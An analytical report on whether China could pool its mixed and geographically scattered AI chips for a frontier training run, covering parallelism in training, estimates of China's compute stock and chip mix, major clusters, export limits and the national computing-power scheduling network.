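# Could China pool its scattered and mixed AI chips for frontier training?

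## What pooling compute means and how a large training run works

China's AI accelerators, the processors that do the parallel arithmetic behind modern AI, come from Nvidia, Huawei and several smaller makers. They sit in data centres owned by internet companies, telecom carriers and local governments. Pooling compute means using chips with different owners, types or locations for one AI effort. The idea drew wide attention in April 2025 through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. In the story, China's leadership nationalises AI research and gathers the country's chips for one developer, a fictional company named DeepCent.

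In the story, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and almost half of that is used by a collective led by DeepCent. Over 80% of new chips go to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power station. By February 2027 the site holds 40% of the national stock, or 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts in November 2026, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile by the research institute Epoch AI based on satellite images and company disclosures. That is about a twenty-fifth of the computing capacity that the story places at Tianwan three months later. Google alone has roughly four times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies combined, according to estimates collected by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues.

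The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most developers wanted in 2024, and an H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, converts chips to H100-equivalents by processing performance alone and counts only those at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. This makes a national stock easy to add up, but it leaves out the chips' memory, links, software and location, which largely determine whether they can work together.

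The stock in the story is a mix of different chips. It doubles in a year, from 1.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents, with the addition of about 2 million Huawei 910C chips (worth 800,000 H100s), some 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s (450,000) and a million or so weaker chips that Nvidia may legally sell to China (250,000). Kokotajlo and colleagues grant in a note that unlike chips are hard to connect, that chips from other makers lack CUDA, the software platform through which programs use Nvidia's chips, and that the training code becomes slower and breaks more often. They say that fixing all this is "mostly a matter of effort and testing", and in the story a stolen American model does it within a month or two, but they cite no experiment to support this. How plausible it is depends a good deal on the kind of pooling.

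### Four forms of pooling

From the loosest to the tightest, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Scheduling separate jobs on different machines. Each job runs from start to finish on one set of matching chips in one place, and the pool only decides which job goes where. DeepCent's collective begins this way: its members first share ideas, and by the end of 2026 one campus might run pretraining while another handles synthetic data and another runs experiments.
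2. Running one job on mixed chips. Nvidia and Ascend processors (Ascend is Huawei's line) take part in the same training run, in the same building. They need software that both can run, and some way of giving the slower ones less to do.
3. Running one job across distant sites. The chips may be identical, but the links between cities carry far less data per chip than the links inside a hall, and every message takes longer to arrive. In *AI 2027* the leading American company trains like this, with campuses across the country and billions of dollars' worth of fibre between them.
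4. Moving chips to one site. Here the obstacles are owners, lorries, buildings and power. In the story most of the concentration comes from sending new chips to Tianwan, which is easier than uprooting installed ones.

The order is not strict. Moving chips to one site solves the problem of distance, but a hall with five kinds of accelerator is still a mixed cluster. Pooling is also not a problem only for China. Dean estimated that OpenAI rented compute from at least three providers in 2024, and doubted that the connections between its data centres were good enough to train a model much larger than about 100,000 H100s in one place could train.

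### What happens in one training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights by repeating one short cycle many times, until the model predicts text well.

In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights and hands the result to the next, and at the end comes a prediction of each next token, a word or piece of a word. The true text supplies the right answer, so the program can compute a single number for how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass it works back through the layers and finds, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. These values together are the gradient. Then comes the update, in which each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. With N groups of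 chips, each working on its own share of the batch, the simplest version of the rule is

w(new) = w(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from each group and η is a small step size. Practical versions add running averages of earlier gradients, but the structure is the same.

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and an H100 has less than 100 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than twenty H100s. Engineers therefore split the work across many chips, in three main ways.

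Data parallelism splits each batch of text among several complete copies of the model. The copies exchange no data until the backward pass ends, when each needs the average of all the gradients. The chips compute this average through an all-reduce, a type of collective operation, which is a data exchange involving a whole group of chips. The gradient is as large as the model, so each copy of a trillion-weight model contributes about 2 terabytes per step.

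Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips. No chip can finish a layer alone, so the chips exchange partial results within every layer, typically twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A 100-layer model therefore needs about 400 exchanges for each portion of the batch, and the chips may have to wait at each one. Delay slows this work as much as low bandwidth does, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a single server or a supernode, a group of accelerators with links so fast that they work almost as one machine.

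Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. For example, one group of chips holds the first ten layers, the next group holds layers eleven to twenty, and the text passes through the groups in order. Each group sends the next one only the output of its last layer, and receives only the matching gradient on the way back. Ten groups have nine boundaries, so each portion of the batch requires 18 transfers, compared with 400 under tensor parallelism. If the model represents each token by 10,000 two-byte numbers, each transfer for a portion of 10,000 tokens carries 200 megabytes. Some chips sit idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and empties. Engineers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into many small portions.

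Large runs combine all three methods, with tensor parallelism within the supernode, pipeline parallelism between neighbouring machines and data parallelism across the whole cluster. Many current models also send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which are on different chips. This adds exchanges between chips in every layer, and these need links about as fast as those for tensor parallelism. If a run has to span two kinds of chip or two cities, the natural place to split it is between complete copies of the model, because the copies exchange a lot of data but only once per step.

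The update rule above requires all the gradients in the sum to come from the same w(old), so every group must deliver its gradient before any group can start the next step. Engineers call this synchronous training. Each step lasts until the slowest participant, the straggler, finishes. If an H100 and a chip 40% as fast, the ratio Kokotajlo and colleagues assign to Huawei's 910C, receive equal shares of the batch, the H100 is idle for 60% of every step, and the pair does no more work than two of the slower chips would.

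Broken chips hold up a training run just as slow ones do. If each accelerator failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 300,000 would have about 160 failures a day, or one every nine minutes. Unless operators can quickly swap in a spare and restart from a recent saved copy of the weights, all the other chips sit idle. This is already hard with one type of chip in one building, and each added chip type or site creates more possible causes of delay.

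### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Everything so far describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Path to Staff's *How a Pile of Random Numbers Learns to Talk* describes the usual three stages of a model's life, in which pretraining sets the weights, post-training refines them, and inference uses them to answer people. These stages place very different demands on a pool of chips.

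Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model produces rollouts, which are attempted answers or sequences of actions, a program or another model scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training step is synchronous, as in pretraining, but producing the rollouts is not. Each copy of the model works on its own problem without communicating with the other copies. It needs only updated weights now and then, and it sends back little more than text and scores. The copies can therefore run on chips from different makers in different provinces, as long as each copy fits on one well-connected machine or group of machines. Serving users needs even less coordination, since each customer's request is independent of the others.

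Only a small share of a developer's compute may need tight coupling. Dean estimates that a leading American company in 2026 uses 40% of its compute for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic data, 28% for serving outside customers, and the rest for experiments, internal use and monitoring. Post-training takes 60% of the training share, which would leave only 16% of the total for pretraining. Dean calls these numbers a best guess, and a poorer developer might divide its compute quite differently. If they are roughly right, the loosest form of pooling is more useful than it sounds, because scattered chips could take over serving and data generation and leave the best clusters free for pretraining.

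### The reference run

"Frontier training" needs a size. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a convenient yardstick, the reference run, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers of a stated precision. An H100 performs about 10^15 of them per second at 16-bit precision. No large run gets the full speed out of its chips, because of waiting and communication, so assume a utilisation of 40%, as Dean does for most of the forecast. Then:

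10^27 FLOP / (10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds

One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the division gives about 290,000 H100s. Their combined peak speed is 290 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second).

The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the run needs about 386,000 chips. That rate is closer to the one implied by Dean's own estimate for OpenAI's 2024 pretraining run (3 × 10^26 FLOP from 100,000 H100s in four months). Training in 8-bit arithmetic lowers the requirement to around 145,000 if the other original assumptions stay the same, because an H100 does twice as many operations per second at that precision. A longer run also needs fewer chips, up to a point. Epoch AI found that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once developers can no longer extend the schedule,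 they have to add chips or spread the run over more clusters.

One estimate supports using 10^27 operations as the size of a frontier training run in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly that many in total, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), which notes that such figures are estimates because the large companies publish no details. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, traces the same number to a *New York Times* article built on Epoch AI's estimates, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

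The hardware allows a rough check. OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 GPUs at Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Dean rates at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 40% utilisation gives between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. This agrees with the earlier estimate, though the chip type and the utilisation are both assumptions. Epoch AI's public summary of its data still lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, but that entry looks out of date.

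So the reference run is about the size of the largest run with a public estimate in 2026. It may be a little harsh as a test of pooling, because the figure for GPT-6 Astra doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, and the rollouts included in that total would not have needed 290,000 tightly connected chips.

The yardstick is large but no longer exceptional outside China. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Horinger's 81,000 would need almost a year for the reference run, assuming Ascend chips reach the same 40%.

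The yardstick will also soon be out of date. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Infobae reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips running for the same 100 days, the training run would use roughly 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

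## How much AI compute China has, who holds it and where

By every recent estimate, China has far more AI compute than the 290,000 H100s that the reference run needs. Published figures range from about 1 million H100-equivalents to an implied 6 million. Much of the gap comes from which chips each analyst counted. Some counted only chips that Chinese companies bought openly, some added smuggled chips, and some also added chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

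### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (Aqib Zakaria, April 2026) gives the most detailed count. It estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes 904,000 from Chinese-made chips, about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggled chips, and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without the rented capacity, about 1.8 million are in China.

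The first two numbers rest on company filings and sales estimates, and their error ranges are fairly narrow. The other two come from Monte Carlo simulations. A program draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, repeats this 200,000 times and reports the spread of the totals. The medians can change a lot with new reports. Zakaria's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A colleague, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, and ChinaTalk published his result the next day, also about 2.8 million. The match adds only limited confidence, because Corvino calls the demand-side method the less precise of the two and any such estimate has to assume how many chips are working at a given moment.

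Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure blends two estimates, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The first, on the export side, adds up every case in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 in total, and scales this up by assuming that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by a typical vendor's volume. Epoch AI describes 660,000 as about a third of China's total, which implies roughly 2 million in the country at the end of 2025, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million.

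Estimates for late 2026 are much higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of the current total is rented abroad, which leaves 3.6 million in China. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply and estimated that rented clusters fit for frontier work hold roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These two figures imply a total near 6 million, though the newsletter calls its numbers illustrative.

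Adding Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000, to Zakaria's 1.8 million gives about 2.7 million. Smugglers and smaller Chinese makers could plausibly have supplied the other 900,000 needed to reach the institute's figure of 3.6 million. A further million is harder to account for, so 3.6 million looks like the better guess for the stock inside China.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page has a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million, which includes rented capacity, is about 14% of a world total of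 20 million.

The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of AI compute at about 11.5%. It uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures chips by the power they draw. In H100-equivalents, the same chips make up about 5%, because Chinese hardware uses more electricity per operation. The lower figure is the relevant one for training.

### The official figures

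The Chinese government publishes its own total for the country's AI compute. In June 2025 it was 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). By the end of that year it was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to a government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. By the end of June 2026 it was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The China Daily article doesn't give the precision, but a 177% increase from 788 is 2,183, so the newest figure is almost certainly also at 16-bit precision.

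Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops (297 EFLOPS) of AI compute in May 2026, about one-seventh of the national total, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. That implies a national total of about 2,080 EFLOPS, which is consistent with the other national figures.

An H100 performs 0.989 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the conversion is short:

297,000 / 0.989 ≈ 300,000 H100-equivalents in Inner Mongolia

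2,185,000 / 0.989 ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents nationally

The second result falls between the independent estimates for the end of 2025 and those for late 2026, which is somewhat reassuring, but there are several reasons to distrust it.

Numerical precision matters most in converting official capacity to H100 equivalents. If some local governments report 8-bit rather than 16-bit speeds, their share of the total halves in H100 terms, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Official ratings may also be too high. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* reports that Shenzhen's newest cluster has roughly 14,000 Ascend 910C chips and an official capacity of 14,000 petaflops, or one petaflop per chip. The hardware table in Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, lists the 910C's 16-bit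 speed as 0.752 petaflops. At that speed, 14,000 petaflops would take about 19,000 chips, so either the cluster has more chips than reported or its capacity is overstated by about a third.

Adding up operations per second also counts old chips in full. Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, does 256 teraflops, so four of them count as slightly more than one H100. Each has only 32 GB of memory, and nobody would choose them for a frontier run.

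It is also unclear whether all the capacity in the official total is running. The first half of 2026 added 595 EFLOPS, about 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year. Chips from other suppliers could explain such a large increase, but so could provinces counting data halls before they are filled. In May 2025 the intelligence company Strider (2025) identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, of which only 106 were operating.

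### The mix of chips

The table shows Zakaria's count of the chips inside China, which ChinaTalk published in April 2026. Figures for some smaller makers stop in mid-2025, and the number of smuggled chips is the one Epoch AI attributes to the same model.

| Chips | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
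| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia (mostly H100, H200, B200) | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren | 195,000 | 37,000 |
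| Total | about 4.8 million | about 1.8 million |

China's stock consists of nearly 5 million chips from twelve makers, and the average chip is equivalent to less than two-fifths of an H100. The most common model by far is the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under American export limits. It is a poor chip for pretraining, with about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it has plenty of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

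This section counts each Huawei 910C as 77% of an H100. *AI 2027* put the figure at 40%. Blablová and Rahman mention tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that found about 60%. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs would be worth 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000. Nobody has run comparable public tests on most of the smaller makers' chips.

The chips added in 2026 make the mix more awkward for training, because half of Huawei's expected Ascend output is a type it did not design for that purpose. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year: about 430,000 910Cs, which use up older foreign memory, 320,000 of the new 950DT, and 750,000 of the 950PR. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, and gave it half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

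### Who holds the chips, and where

No one has published a good breakdown by owner. Epoch AI puts all mainland buyers in one category, and Blablová and Rahman say only that dozens of developers share the supply.

The big internet companies appear to have most of the good Nvidia chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have amassed large stockpiles and are first in line for the best Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (December 2026). Alibaba and Baidu also have their own chip businesses. Specialist AI labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are in a much weaker position, and some will probably struggle to keep releasing models, according to the same article. Much of China's talent for training frontier models therefore works at firms with few chips.

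Telecom carriers and local governments also own capacity. China Mobile, the largest carrier, has contracted more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily. That is about 40 times the current power of Huawei's Horinger site, but it includes data centres that have not been built yet. More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, often with subsidies, and technology firms and state-owned enterprises lead the projects. Strider counted 856 organisations involved in the build-out. RAND, the American research institute, judged in *Full Stack* (2025) that the state's support for AI includes a wasteful allocation of chips among companies.

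The type of chip increasingly depends on the type of owner. Tao reports that new guidelines require any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects still under way. Private companies keep the Nvidia chips they have, so a pool that joined the internet firms to the municipal centres would mix Nvidia and domestic chips from the start.

Among regions with large holdings, only Inner Mongolia has a recent official figure, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. AI compute makes up 94% of its computing capacity, which is unusual among the western provinces. Tao found in late 2025 that many western sites still concentrated on ordinary computing and storage, while the most advanced facilities were in the richest cities. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, about a seventh of the official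 figure. The rest would have to be in other operators' data halls, which no public satellite count covers.

### Compute rented abroad

Zakaria's total includes about a million H100-equivalents outside China (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). These chips matter disproportionately for frontier training. ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that Chinese labs can use for frontier training, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Participants at a Shanghai conference in July said that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at offshore partners (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

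Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, holds most of the rest.

Beijing can't bring any of this compute to China, because foreign companies such as the American firm Oracle own or run the data centres and American export law governs the chips inside them. The United States can also cut off Chinese companies' access. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. It is uncertain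 how strictly Washington will enforce the rule, which doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. A national pool should still leave this compute out.

### The largest clusters

Huawei's Horinger campus is the largest site in China with a well-documented chip count. Epoch AI estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI worked out the site's power from the cooling equipment visible on the roofs, then inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. The campus grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. A fourth building could take it to 104,000 by the end of December. The chips are in separate buildings in two zones, so even here a training run using all of them would have to span several buildings. A sister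 campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, is planned to reach about 151,000 by December 2027.

The Shenzhen cluster is far smaller, with 14,000 Ascend 910Cs that came into full service in March 2026. At the chip's published speed, they equal about 10,700 H100s. The cluster would take more than seven years to complete the reference run.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test. JD Cloud, the cloud arm of an online retailer, plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the chipmaker Moore Threads (Global Times, 2026). The cluster would have more chips than Horinger, but the Moore Threads chips in Zakaria's count are worth 0.15 of an H100 each, so at that rate it would equal about 15,000 H100s. A newer chip would raise that figure. Moore Threads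 had shipped only 25,000 chips in total by mid-2025, so the plan assumes a big increase in production.

Some clusters in China also run on smuggled Blackwell chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* mentions several large ones but gives no sizes. Industry insiders told its reporters that these clusters fall far short of what the labs need for training.

### Idle capacity

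There is no good national figure for how much of this hardware is in use. The reported rates come from individual sites and measure different things. Shenzhen's cluster has an overall utilisation of 92%, according to the project's own materials, and customers had taken the whole of its first phase. The 92% is probably the share of chips that customers have booked, not how much arithmetic the chips perform, which is what the 40% in the reference run refers to. For the area around Horinger, Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

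Both are relatively good sites, since one is in a rich city with plenty of AI companies and Huawei runs the other for itself. The worry, which officials seem to share, is about small municipal centres built because subsidies were available. At a conference in September 2026, the chief engineer of China's industry ministry named better utilisation as a next step, and the chief engineer of a government research academy said attention had moved from building centres to whether firms can find and use the computing power in them. The ministry's plan to connect the centres is partly meant to address this.

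A half-empty data centre is easier for the state to requisition than ByteDance's busiest cluster. But requisitioning it adds little to a pool if it is underused because its chips are slow or because customers cannot get their software to run on them.

### What limits new supply

China's stock of AI compute is growing, but it can't grow fast enough to meet the ministry's target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, about 10 million H100-equivalents.

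Both the American and Chinese governments restrict chip imports, which is one limit on China's AI compute. Since January 2026 the United States has allowed companies to apply for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Beijing has in effect blocked the chip to protect domestic makers, although traders reportedly hold a large number in Hong Kong. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese firms to have their own chip designs made abroad. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report that ChinaTalk cites.

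The processor is the smaller problem for chips made in China. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend processors on a 7-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them. However, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, by the investor Heffernan, attributes to the Center for a New American Security an estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90% at TSMC. If so, SMIC uses about three and a half wafers for every one that TSMC would need.

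Memory is the tighter constraint. Each training chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascends use Chinese HBM. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has started making HBM3, a generation South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable.

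Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That is only a little more than it makes now with some stockpiled foreign HBM. Smuggled memory would raise the number, and so would Huawei's expansion if the factories improve faster than expected.

### The stock in reference runs

Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would in theory be enough for six reference runs at once, or about 23 a year. The official figure of 2,185 EFLOPS would be enough for seven and a half at once, and the Institute for Progress's estimate of 3.6 million H100-equivalents would be enough for twelve. All three calculations assume that every AI chip in China is used only for these runs and reaches 40% of its peak speed.

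China's chips would support far fewer runs if each run used a single type of chip. All the Ascend 910Cs in Zakaria's count would support 1.7 runs at their published speed, or 1.3 at the speed DeepSeek measured. Huawei's 2026 output of the same chip would add roughly one more. The smuggled Nvidia chips would support 1.6, or 2.3 with Epoch AI's higher estimate, but they span several generations, and vendors sold some in lots of a few hundred. All the H20s in the country would support about three-quarters of a run, and the chips of the nine smaller Chinese makers combined would support 0.7.

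## Sharing out separate jobs through a national network

China's AI chips would support only one or two training runs per chip type. The loosest form of pooling, which only shares out separate jobs, avoids much of this problem because different types of chips never have to work together. China has been building a system for this since 2021. Officials can now see most of the country's AI compute, but at last count they could assign work to only about 7% of it.

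### Hubs, monitors and a marketplace

The network's physical base is East Data, West Computing, a programme that Beijing launched in February 2022 to process data from the crowded east in regions where land and electricity are cheaper. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) explains that the programme has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Three hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong. The others are Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger campus. Some sites were built from scratch, such as Qingyang in Gansu, which had no large server hall in 2021. China Mobile and others plan 22 more data centre buildings there this year.

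By the end of March 2026 the hubs held more than 80% of China's 1,880 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English service. Their share is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in eight regions, so the chips are less scattered than the long list of owners suggests. But each hub is a region with many separate sites, and the one around Shanghai covers parts of several provinces.

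Two government bodies each run a platform on top of this. The National Data Administration has a test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) reports that it receives live data on 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the China Computing Power Platform, which combines monitoring with a marketplace. In September 2026 the ministry announced that the platform had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports that ten provincial-level regions had connected to it by August 2025 and that work to connect all 31 is under way.

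The marketplace began as a way to sell surplus capacity. Many data centres in the west were running at 20% to 30% of capacity in 2025, and the ministry worked with the three state telecom carriers on a national cloud service that would offer the spare machines to anyone who needed them. In July 2025 the marketplace had just over 1,000 users and 100 suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Registrations are weak evidence of use, since a firm can sign up without buying any computing time.

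The data administration's platform also monitors many chips that it can't assign work to. At the end of 2025 it monitored 1,129 facilities but had only 110 EFLOPS of compute available to schedule, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The national total was then 1,590 EFLOPS. The schedulable compute was equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Even if all of it had been one type of chip in one hall, the reference run would have taken almost nine months. Xinhua's report on the September announcement names cross-region scheduling as the next task, so the gap between monitored and schedulable compute probably remains wide.

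An earlier scheme by Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei, China Computing Net, was meant to join AI centres and supercomputers with different chips into one grid and supply computing as a public utility. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, saw the value of this for a country short of advanced chips. But it warned of bureaucratic infighting and doubted that firms would set competition aside and share their machines. Those doubts still apply, because a shared pool needs cooperation as well as engineering.

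### From registration to the bill

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou wants to generate a large batch of synthetic data on somebody else's idle chips. The job has to go through six steps, any of which can go wrong.

Chip owners must register the model, number, memory, links, software versions and free hours of their chips. Xinhua's report acknowledges that officials had lacked a clear inventory and that monitoring lagged behind events. Automatic reporting should help with both problems, but it does less to remove incentives to misreport. A city that built a centre with subsidies has reason to overstate what the centre can do, and an internet company may prefer to keep the size of its stock secret. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that it is unclear how the state network would work alongside the private data centres of firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

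Next the lab must describe the job in terms that a scheduler can use. The petaflop, the unit of the official statistics, is nearly useless here. A request for 100 petaflops at 16-bit precision could be met with 101 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or 391 of Huawei's first Ascend 910s with 32 GB each. Many programs that run well on the H100s would not start on the old Ascends. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the scheduler needs information on a job's urgency, its budget and the type of chip it requires. A common format is on the way. The ministry's 2025 plan called for standards and identifiers by 2026, according to CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025), and a national committee has issued nine technical documents. Getting hundreds of operators to follow them is harder.

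The mix of chips first causes problems when the network matches jobs to machines. Some centres use Nvidia chips and CUDA, while others use Ascends and CANN, Huawei's equivalent platform. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* concludes that the two cannot form a single seamless cloud, and that the ministry may have to let customers choose their hardware. The pool can still handle separate jobs by keeping one queue for each kind of chip. But spare machines in one queue can't serve the other, so idle Ascends are no use to a customer whose program exists only in a CUDA version.

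Hanso cites a Beijing industry association, which found that western centres could not run some of the tasks sent from the east because the operating systems differed or a job written for GPUs had been sent to a cluster of ordinary processors. A job can also be too large for any one site. Ten sites with 100 free chips each can run a thousand one-chip jobs, but they can't run a single job that needs 512 linked chips.

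The official targets for this step are modest. In February 2025 MIIT invited companies and institutes to build a system that could manage at least five centres with different hardware by 2026, with at least six scheduling algorithms and trials in two industries (*Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, 2025). The chosen teams have up to two years to finish, so the formal evaluation may not come until 2027.

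The data also has to be sent to the computing site. A private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month (roughly $24,000), and for some tasks the line makes up 75% of the total cost, according to Hanso. At that speed, 40 terabytes of text, about 10 trillion tokens, would take 3.7 days to arrive, compared with 53 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Some routes are also indirect. Data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, before heading towards the coast.

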